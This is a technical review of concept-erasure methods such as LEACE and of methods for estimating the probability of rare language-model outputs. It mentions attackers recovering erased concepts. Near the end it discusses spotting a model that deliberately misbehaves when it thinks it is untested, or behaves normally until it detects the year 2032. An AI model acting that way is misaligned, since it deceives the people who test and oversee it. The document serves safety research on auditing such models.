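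INLP nearly solves sycophancy but LEACE does not, although Avitan and colleagues write that linear methods already solve it. INLP is an older method that repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction the classifier uses, often dozens of times. LEACE deletes only one direction for a two-class concept.

In the Gemma-3-12B row, the probe's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.6% after the deletions. Deleting directions can't add information, so the information must have been there after LEACE and the probe missed it. A network that gives every input the same answer has accuracy exactly equal to guessing. This can happen because no information remains or because training went badly. Gemma 3's very large activations might cause such training problems.

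The results for MANCE++ are probably somewhat optimistic for another reason. Avitan and colleagues evaluated every step of the procedure on the test data and reported the step with the result closest to chance, among those that lowered performance on a related task by at most five percentage points. They acknowledge that their figures are measurements with one kind of probe, not a guarantee. MANCE++ also takes about eight minutes to process a set of activations that LEACE processes in four seconds.

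Saillenfest and Lemberger designed LEOPARD to match the classes' entire distributions. It learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that compares the average similarity of pairs of points. With the similarity $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so in principle it detects both the unequal variances and the coin toss. One version runs LEACE first, because a small discrepancy does not guarantee exactly equal means.

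Unlike LEACE, LEOPARD depends on the units of each coordinate. Saillenfest and Lemberger set $\sigma$ to the average distance between activations, which an outlier dimension can dominate. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, $\sigma$ is at least about 113, and differences in the ordinary-sized coordinates hardly change the similarity between two activations. Standardising the activations first would reduce the problem.

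Linear probes can't detect any of this leakage. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures how strongly activations encode a concept by how much a probe improves on the best constant prediction, and its main setting uses a linear probe. LEACE guarantees that a linear probe's improvement is zero on the data used to fit the erasure, even if a nonlinear classifier would be right 92% of the time.

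### New data and extreme tokens

LEACE makes the class means exactly equal only in the sample used to fit it, as He and colleagues point out. The difference that remains in new data depends on the size of that sample, even when the data are Gaussian. Suppose two Gaussian classes in 4,096 dimensions have the same covariance and the best classifier is right 84% of the time. If a researcher estimates the class means from 7,200 examples, random errors tilt the direction that LEACE removes. A linear classifier trained on plenty of new labelled data could then be right 73% of the time, even if the researcher knows the covariance exactly. If the researcher estimates the means from 4.2 million independent examples instead, the figure falls to 51%.

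Avitan and colleagues fitted their erasers to 7,200 examples and trained their probes on the same ones. After erasure, the class means of those examples are exactly equal, so a linear probe trained on them can't find any linear signal that remains in other examples. An attacker with newly labeled examples might recover more than their results suggest.

Massive activations can cause a failure that more data would not fix. Suppose two equally common classes have means of 1 and −1 in one coordinate, with unit variance. A second coordinate equals 1,000 on one in every 2,048 tokens, always in the positive class, and is a standard Gaussian on the rest. These rare tokens raise the positive class's mean in the second coordinate by about 0.98.

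LEACE has to cancel this difference too, and with two classes it can remove only one direction. It lowers the second coordinate on ordinary positive tokens until they offset the rare extreme ones. This makes the class means equal over all tokens, but ordinary tokens of the two classes still differ by 0.98 in the second coordinate. A linear classifier trained on ordinary tokens alone can use this difference to tell the classes apart. The table shows its accuracy, which was 84% before erasure.

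| Extreme value | Accuracy on ordinary tokens after LEACE |
|---:|---:|
| None | 50% |
| 64 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 2,557, the average peak in LLaMA2-7B | 78% |
| 10,000 | 84% |

The larger the extreme value, the less LEACE hides the concept on ordinary tokens. This effect requires a link between massive activations and the concept, which is plausible for parts of speech because in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop in a text has massive activations, and a full stop is always punctuation.

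Belrose and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their whole-model experiments by applying LEACE after each layer's normalisation. At a width of 4,096, normalisation limits every value to 64 before the learned gain, which corresponds to the second row. A researcher who edits the raw residual stream doesn't have this protection. Leaving extreme tokens out of the fit, as for a Mahalanobis detector, would hide the concept on ordinary tokens, but the extreme tokens would still reveal their class.

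*LEACE* doesn't measure the effect of massive activations. A direct test would fit one eraser with the extreme tokens and another without them, then train new probes on ordinary tokens from other texts.

The paper does report a numerical failure that extreme tokens could help explain. In early experiments that erased a concept at every layer, the activations at certain layers of some models grew too large for the computer to represent. Orthogonal projections never caused this. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to LEACE's ability to lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection can't do. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE lengthens a vector by a factor of at most 1.25, but this limit rises to 1,000 when the first coordinate is multiplied by 1,000.

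But LEACE can't increase the total variance of the data it was fitted to. Each coordinate of the result is what remains of the original coordinate after a least-squares projection, so its variance can't increase. The growth must therefore come from rounding errors, inputs unlike the fitting data, or the way later layers respond to the edit. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the calculated variance increased. The mixture still equalises the class means, because both parts do.

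### Concepts that come with other concepts

Erasing everything that predicts a concept may remove more than a researcher wants. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes only two verbs, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. Knowing which verb comes next reveals whether it is singular or plural, so an eraser that removed all information about grammatical number would also have to remove the information about which verb comes next.

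He and colleagues prove a related conflict for linear erasure. Their main case is a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a tube who have the diagnosis, and $\pi_0$ the share among patients without one. Suppose that erasure works within each diagnosis group, so that the mean vector is $m_1$ for everyone with a collapsed lung and $m_0$ for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. The overall means of patients with and without a tube then differ by

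$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

LEACE makes this difference zero. If tubes and diagnoses are related, it can be zero only if $m_1 = m_0$, and then the vectors no longer contain a linear signal for the diagnosis. So if a hospital equalises the overall means but keeps the diagnosis signal, tube status remains visible within at least one diagnosis group.

Suppose $\pi_1$ is 0.8, $\pi_0$ is 0.2, and the two diagnoses' means differ by 2 on a coordinate with unit variance. If a tube shifts the coordinate equally in both groups, the shift must be −1.2 for the overall means to be equal. Within each group, the coordinate predicts tube status with an AUROC of 0.80 (after reversing its sign). Across all patients, its AUROC is only 0.52, so an auditor who ignored the diagnosis would see almost no leakage.

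He and colleagues found leakage of this kind after LEACE in four image models, across 85 pairs of facial attributes such as those in celebrity photographs, and also in chest X-rays. Their alternative removes the mean differences within each task group. On the X-rays, it restored most of the performance that linear diagnosis classifiers had lost under LEACE, with little additional leakage within the groups. This conflict doesn't depend on the shape of the data's distribution, because even in jointly Gaussian data, two independent variables can become correlated once a third is held fixed.

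The experiments all used images, but results from *LEACE* suggest that the same thing happens with text. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between the shares of men and women it classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. LEACE equalises the mean vectors of men and women only over all professions together, so the means can still differ within a profession, where the gap is measured.

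### When linear erasure is enough

LEACE is enough for many applications if everything that later uses the activations is linear. Every linear score then has the same average in each class, and a linear predictor trained with a convex loss on the data used to fit LEACE does no better than a constant prediction.

A model's last step is nearly of this kind, because it multiplies the final vector by a matrix to score each possible next word. Guerner and colleagues tested erasure with the model's own word predictions instead of a separate classifier. To remove the influence of correlated features, they combined the concept part of one context's vector with the remainder of another's. By this measure, a single direction found with LEACE contained a large share of the information about whether an English verb is singular or plural. Changing the vector's component along that direction also controlled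 the verbs two models produced, but the same intervention failed for grammatical gender in French. Their measure ignores information the output layer doesn't use, so it can be low even when a nonlinear probe would succeed.

When LEACE is applied in the middle of a model, a single later layer can restore the linear signal it removed, because the later layers are nonlinear. For instance, the feed-forward networks of LLaMA and similar models can approximately square a coordinate. If two classes are distributed as $N(0,1)$ and $N(0,9)$, squaring gives them means of 1 and 9, so a linear classifier can tell them apart.

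Applying LEACE at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing, limits how much later layers can recover an erased concept. They fit the erasers in order, each to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. If one layer restores a linear signal of the concept, the next eraser removes it before it reaches the following layer. But each layer can still use nonlinear traces of the concept to compute its own output.

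Belrose and colleagues scrubbed information about parts of speech from seven models. The table shows the loss for two of them, in bits per byte of text. The frequency baseline predicts each token only from how common it is.

| Treatment | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.24 | 4.17 |
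| Frequency baseline | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no damage, which is good evidence that the models use the directions LEACE removes. The size of the increase is harder to interpret. After scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B predicts text worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make it that bad, so the edits probably disrupt other computations too, which makes the concept seem more important than it is. Any nonlinear information that survives makes the concept seem less important, because the model can still use it.

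## Estimating the probability of rare outputs from fitted activations

LEACE's main guarantee requires only a mean and a covariance matrix. Estimating how often a model produces a very rare output also requires the far tails of the activations, which the mean and covariance determine only if the activations are Gaussian. These estimates matter because a widely used model handles far more inputs than any test covers, so a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs could still happen in use. An attacker or a change in the inputs could also make it much more common.

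Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a simple version of the problem. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and here it always outputs the token with the highest one. For inputs $x$ drawn from a known distribution $\mathcal D$, the task is to estimate the probability that it outputs a chosen target token $t$,

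$$q_t = P_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[\,z_t(x) > \max_{i\neq t} z_i(x)\,\right],$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$.

The experiments used three small transformers that had one, two and four layers, each with 512 coordinates. The inputs came from eight distributions: hexadecimal characters, camel-case Python names, Python tokens with a final colon, Python tokens with an "if", a person screaming in capital letters, English words, Spanish words, and prompts that set up a pattern by example. Each distribution draws every token independently, so the inputs look like jumbled text.

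For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured by running $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about as much computation as running 65,536 inputs. With that many random inputs, the chance of seeing the target at least once is 48% if its probability is $10^{-5}$ and 0.007% if it is $10^{-9}$.

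### Searching for inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $r$, under which the target is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input:

$$P_{x\sim p}[\text{target}] = E_{x\sim r}\left[\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{target}]\right].$$

Suppose the model outputs the target only if three positions hold three particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The target then has a probability of $10^{-9}$. If $r$ raises each token's probability to 1 in 2, one input in eight produces the target. Each of those inputs has a weight of $0.002^3 = 8\times10^{-9}$, so the average over all inputs is still $10^{-9}$, and a few hundred inputs are enough to estimate it well.

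Wu and Hilton tested two ways to construct $r$. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position would raise the target's logit, then gives higher probability to tokens that would raise it more. It treats positions separately, so it does badly if, for example, the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs by the target's logit and finds high-scoring ones with a random walk that changes one token at a time.

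Neither method assumes anything about the shape of the activations, but both return zero if they find no input that produces the target. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's account of Wu and Hilton's work there, gives an extreme example. If a model computed the cryptographic hash SHA-256, no feasible search would find an input that produces a given 256-bit output, but treating the hash as random would immediately give a good estimate of that output's probability, $2^{-256}$.

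### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the activations or logits of ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target output, so it doesn't need an input that produces that output.

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the target's logit minus the highest logit, which is zero when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. GLD fits a Gaussian to these differences using their estimated mean and standard deviation, then uses the probability that this Gaussian exceeds zero as its estimate. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a formula shaped like the Gaussian density, which approximates this probability well in the tails.

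GLD assumes more than Gaussian activations. The highest of 48,262 logits is generally not Gaussian even if all the logits are jointly Gaussian, so a poor result for GLD doesn't show that the activations are non-Gaussian.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) instead assumes that two components of each activation are independent. It whitens the activations from just before the model converts them into logits, and finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target. It then splits each whitened activation into a component $a$ along that vector's direction and a remainder $b$ perpendicular to it. Whitening makes $a$ and $b$ uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. QLD combines every $a$ with every $b$ and estimates the target's probability as the share of combinations that produce it. From $n$ inputs, this gives $n^2$ artificial activations. If $n$ is 65,536,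 that is about 4.3 billion, as many as the real inputs used to compute the reference probabilities. QLD avoids checking each combination by sorting the values of $a$ and calculating which ones would produce the target with each $b$.

QLD uses the observed distribution of $a$, including any heavy tail, rather than fitting a Gaussian to it. It assumes Gaussian activations only to treat uncorrelated components as independent. If that assumption fails, the estimate can be too high or too low.

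For example, suppose an input ends in one of 16 equally likely hexadecimal characters. Let $a$ be 1 after "7", −1 after "8" and 0 otherwise, and let one coordinate of $b$ be high only after "e". The two are uncorrelated but never high together. A target output that requires both to be high has probability zero, but QLD estimates 1 in 256. In a scale mixture, large values of $a$ and $b$ tend to occur together, so QLD would underestimate the probability of an output that requires both.

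### Six standard deviations

The choice of tail affects a direct fit such as GLD even more. The table compares a Gaussian with a logistic distribution of the same mean and variance. The logistic is relevant because the pooled activations of GPT-2 and Pythia have logistic-like tails.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Logistic | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
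| 3 | 0.13% | 0.43% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.071% | 22 |
| 6 | $9.9\times10^{-10}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 19,000 |

The probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion under a Gaussian distribution and about one in 53,000 under a logistic one. Those two values span nearly the whole range of probabilities that Wu and Hilton tested.

More data would reduce only a small part of this error. With 65,536 independent Gaussian samples, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 0.3%, which changes the six-sigma probability by about 10%, while the choice of curve changes it by a factor of 19,000. A sample of that size would contain about two values beyond four standard deviations if the data were Gaussian and 46 if they were logistic, so we could use it to detect a wrong Gaussian fit. But it would contain almost no values beyond six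 standard deviations, too few to determine which heavier-tailed curve is right there.

### Why the ranking changed with the scoring rule

Wu and Hilton found that both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. GLD was barely better than giving every target the same well-chosen probability.

This ranking depends on how they scored the estimates. They used the Itakura–Saito loss,

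$$\frac{q}{p} - \log\frac{q}{p} - 1,$$

where $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the estimate. A tenfold overestimate costs 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so they first adjusted every estimate with a formula $ap^c + b$, choosing the constants to minimise the loss.

The adjustment replaces estimates of zero with a sensible guess and corrects an error that all targets share. GLD's poor result after the adjustment suggests that its errors vary greatly from one target to another. But the adjustment uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real failure.

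Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore score the unadjusted estimates. Their loss for a single target is

$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the loss is the same for both errors when $\alpha = 1.5$, and setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

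### A sampler in whitened coordinates

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new activation-based method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones:

1. Whiten 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs, and model each whitened coordinate as an independent Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.
2. Start with 2,000 of the whitened activations. Score each by how far the target's logit is above the highest other logit, or below it.
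3. Discard the lowest-scoring 60% and replace them with copies of the rest.
4. Move every activation through 900 steps of a random walk that follows the fitted distribution but rejects any move below the current cutoff.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cutoff reaches zero, where the model outputs the target. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

If 40% survive each round, reaching a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. Parulekar and Liu did not retest GLD.

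| Model and scoring | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 layer, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 456 | 225 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 2 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 453 | 443 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 4 layers, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 380 | 707 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| 1 layer, $\alpha = 2$ | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers, $\alpha = 2$ | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, $\alpha = 2$ | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

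QLD now beats both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, reversing the original ranking. Parulekar and Liu improved QLD's results by correcting an error in its public code, but the ranking probably changed mainly because of how zero estimates are treated. ITGIS and MHIS often give estimates of zero for the rarest targets, and the original adjustment hid this.

However, the size of their losses is partly arbitrary. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and the chosen $\varepsilon$, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 when the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 when it is $10^{-5}$. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times larger would cut the second loss about tenfold. The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS, by contrast, hardly changes over a wide range of $\varepsilon$.

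Even the best losses correspond to large errors. If every estimate were too high or too low by the same factor, a loss of 17.3 would mean a factor of about 110. QLD mostly overestimates. On Python tokens with a colon, its loss in the one-layer model is 5.3 at $\alpha = 2$, the same as if every estimate were about 550 times too high. This tendency to overestimate helps QLD when underestimates are worse than overestimates, as in a cautious safety audit.

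GA-AMLS has its largest advantage on the rarest targets. QLD did better than GA-AMLS in the two- and four-layer models on targets that occurred at least 2,000 times in the reference sample, which corresponds to a probability of about $5\times10^{-7}$ or more. The reference values for the rarest targets are uncertain because a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly half its value.

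### Whitening for speed and whitening as a model

GA-AMLS uses whitened coordinates for two separate purposes, with different consequences if the fit is poor.

First, whitening makes the random walk more efficient by putting the coordinates on the same scale. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others 1. Without whitening, a random walk with steps of about 1 takes around 10,000 steps to cross the wide coordinate but only a few to cross the others. If the estimated standard deviation of one coordinate is 10% too large, the number of steps needed changes by about a fifth, but the walk still reaches the right answer eventually as long as it follows the correct density.

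The second purpose is to define that density. If a Gaussian model's standard deviation is 10% too large, its tail probability at six true standard deviations from the mean is 25 times too high. Running the walk for longer only brings the estimate closer to this wrong value.

Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method also assumes independent coordinates after whitening, and that whitening doesn't justify this. Their tests suggest that the density causes more trouble than the walk. The scores in the walks they examined lose most of their memory within about 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 allowed. But changing the assumed distribution greatly affected the results on hexadecimal text in the two-layer model, where they tried 12 targets:

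| Distribution of each coordinate | Variance at scale 1 | Targets underestimated at least 1,000-fold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | 0% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.67 | 8% |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.25 | 50% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 92% |

This is direct evidence that a Gaussian model can miss rare outputs, although the choice of distribution mattered much less for English words and for Python tokens with a colon. The result may overstate the role of the tails, because the published algorithm gives the t-distribution a scale of 1, and therefore a variance of 1.67, while the whitened data have a variance of 1. If the other versions used the same scale, those with heavier tails were also wider. The extra width alone could explain much of the difference, because a Gaussian with a variance of 1.67 is about 1,700 times as likely to produce a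 value above 6 as one with a variance of 1. Repeating the test with every distribution rescaled to unit variance would separate the effect of width from that of tail shape.

A scale mixture, in which all coordinates share one random scale, removed the last severe underestimate, which affected one of the 12 target tokens (8%). This fits the idea that whitened coordinates tend to be extreme together, but the improvement is on a single token.

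Other recent methods use a model's internals only to make sampling more efficient. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) generates text from the original model and uses its internal representations to decide which partial texts get more of the sampling budget. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It edits the activations to create an unsafe version of the model, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to match the original. With correct weights, a poor edit makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it towards a particular activation distribution.

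These methods still have to generate examples of the rare behaviour, whereas activation extrapolation can avoid generating them. But GA-AMLS and QLD can count activations that no real text would produce. GA-AMLS is also slow, taking 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS.

### Fitting a distribution at every layer

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a more ambitious approach that starts with a distribution over inputs and models the resulting distribution of activations layer by layer. In the simplest version, each layer transforms a Gaussian, and the method replaces the result with a new Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. This is the best Gaussian approximation as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that divergence mostly reflects typical behaviour and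 can be small even when the approximation is poor in the tails.

Fitting a Gaussian to activations can greatly underestimate the probability of a rare output after a single layer, even when the layer's input is exactly Gaussian. If the input $x$ is a standard Gaussian and the layer replaces negative values with zero, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The output exceeds 4 whenever $x$ does, which is about once in 32,000 draws. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 about once in 3 billion draws, so the fit underestimates the probability by a factor of about 90,000.

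Assuming independence can cause even larger errors. The same article describes a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1%. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of $10^{-40}$. If an unusual situation with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring activated all 20, the true probability would be at least $10^{-6}$. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives an example from Sudoku. Treating the rules for the 27 rows, columns and boxes as independent predicts 0.00003 valid grids, but there are about $7\times10^{21}$.

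The Alignment Research Center argues that the estimates don't need to be accurate to be useful. A model that deliberately misbehaves when it believes nobody is testing it should cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless one, so a rough estimate might distinguish them. This works only if the estimate's error is smaller than the difference between the two models' probabilities of causing a catastrophe. In the repeated tests by Parulekar and Liu, the errors of QLD and GA-AMLS varied between targets with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, expects more from methods that examine a model's internals, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

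One possible improvement is to track higher cumulants as well as the mean and covariance. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wilson Wu and co-workers that does this. The third and fourth cumulants are unstandardised versions of skewness and excess kurtosis. The method can beat random sampling, including on some rare events, but Wu and co-workers tested it on wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, not on trained transformers.
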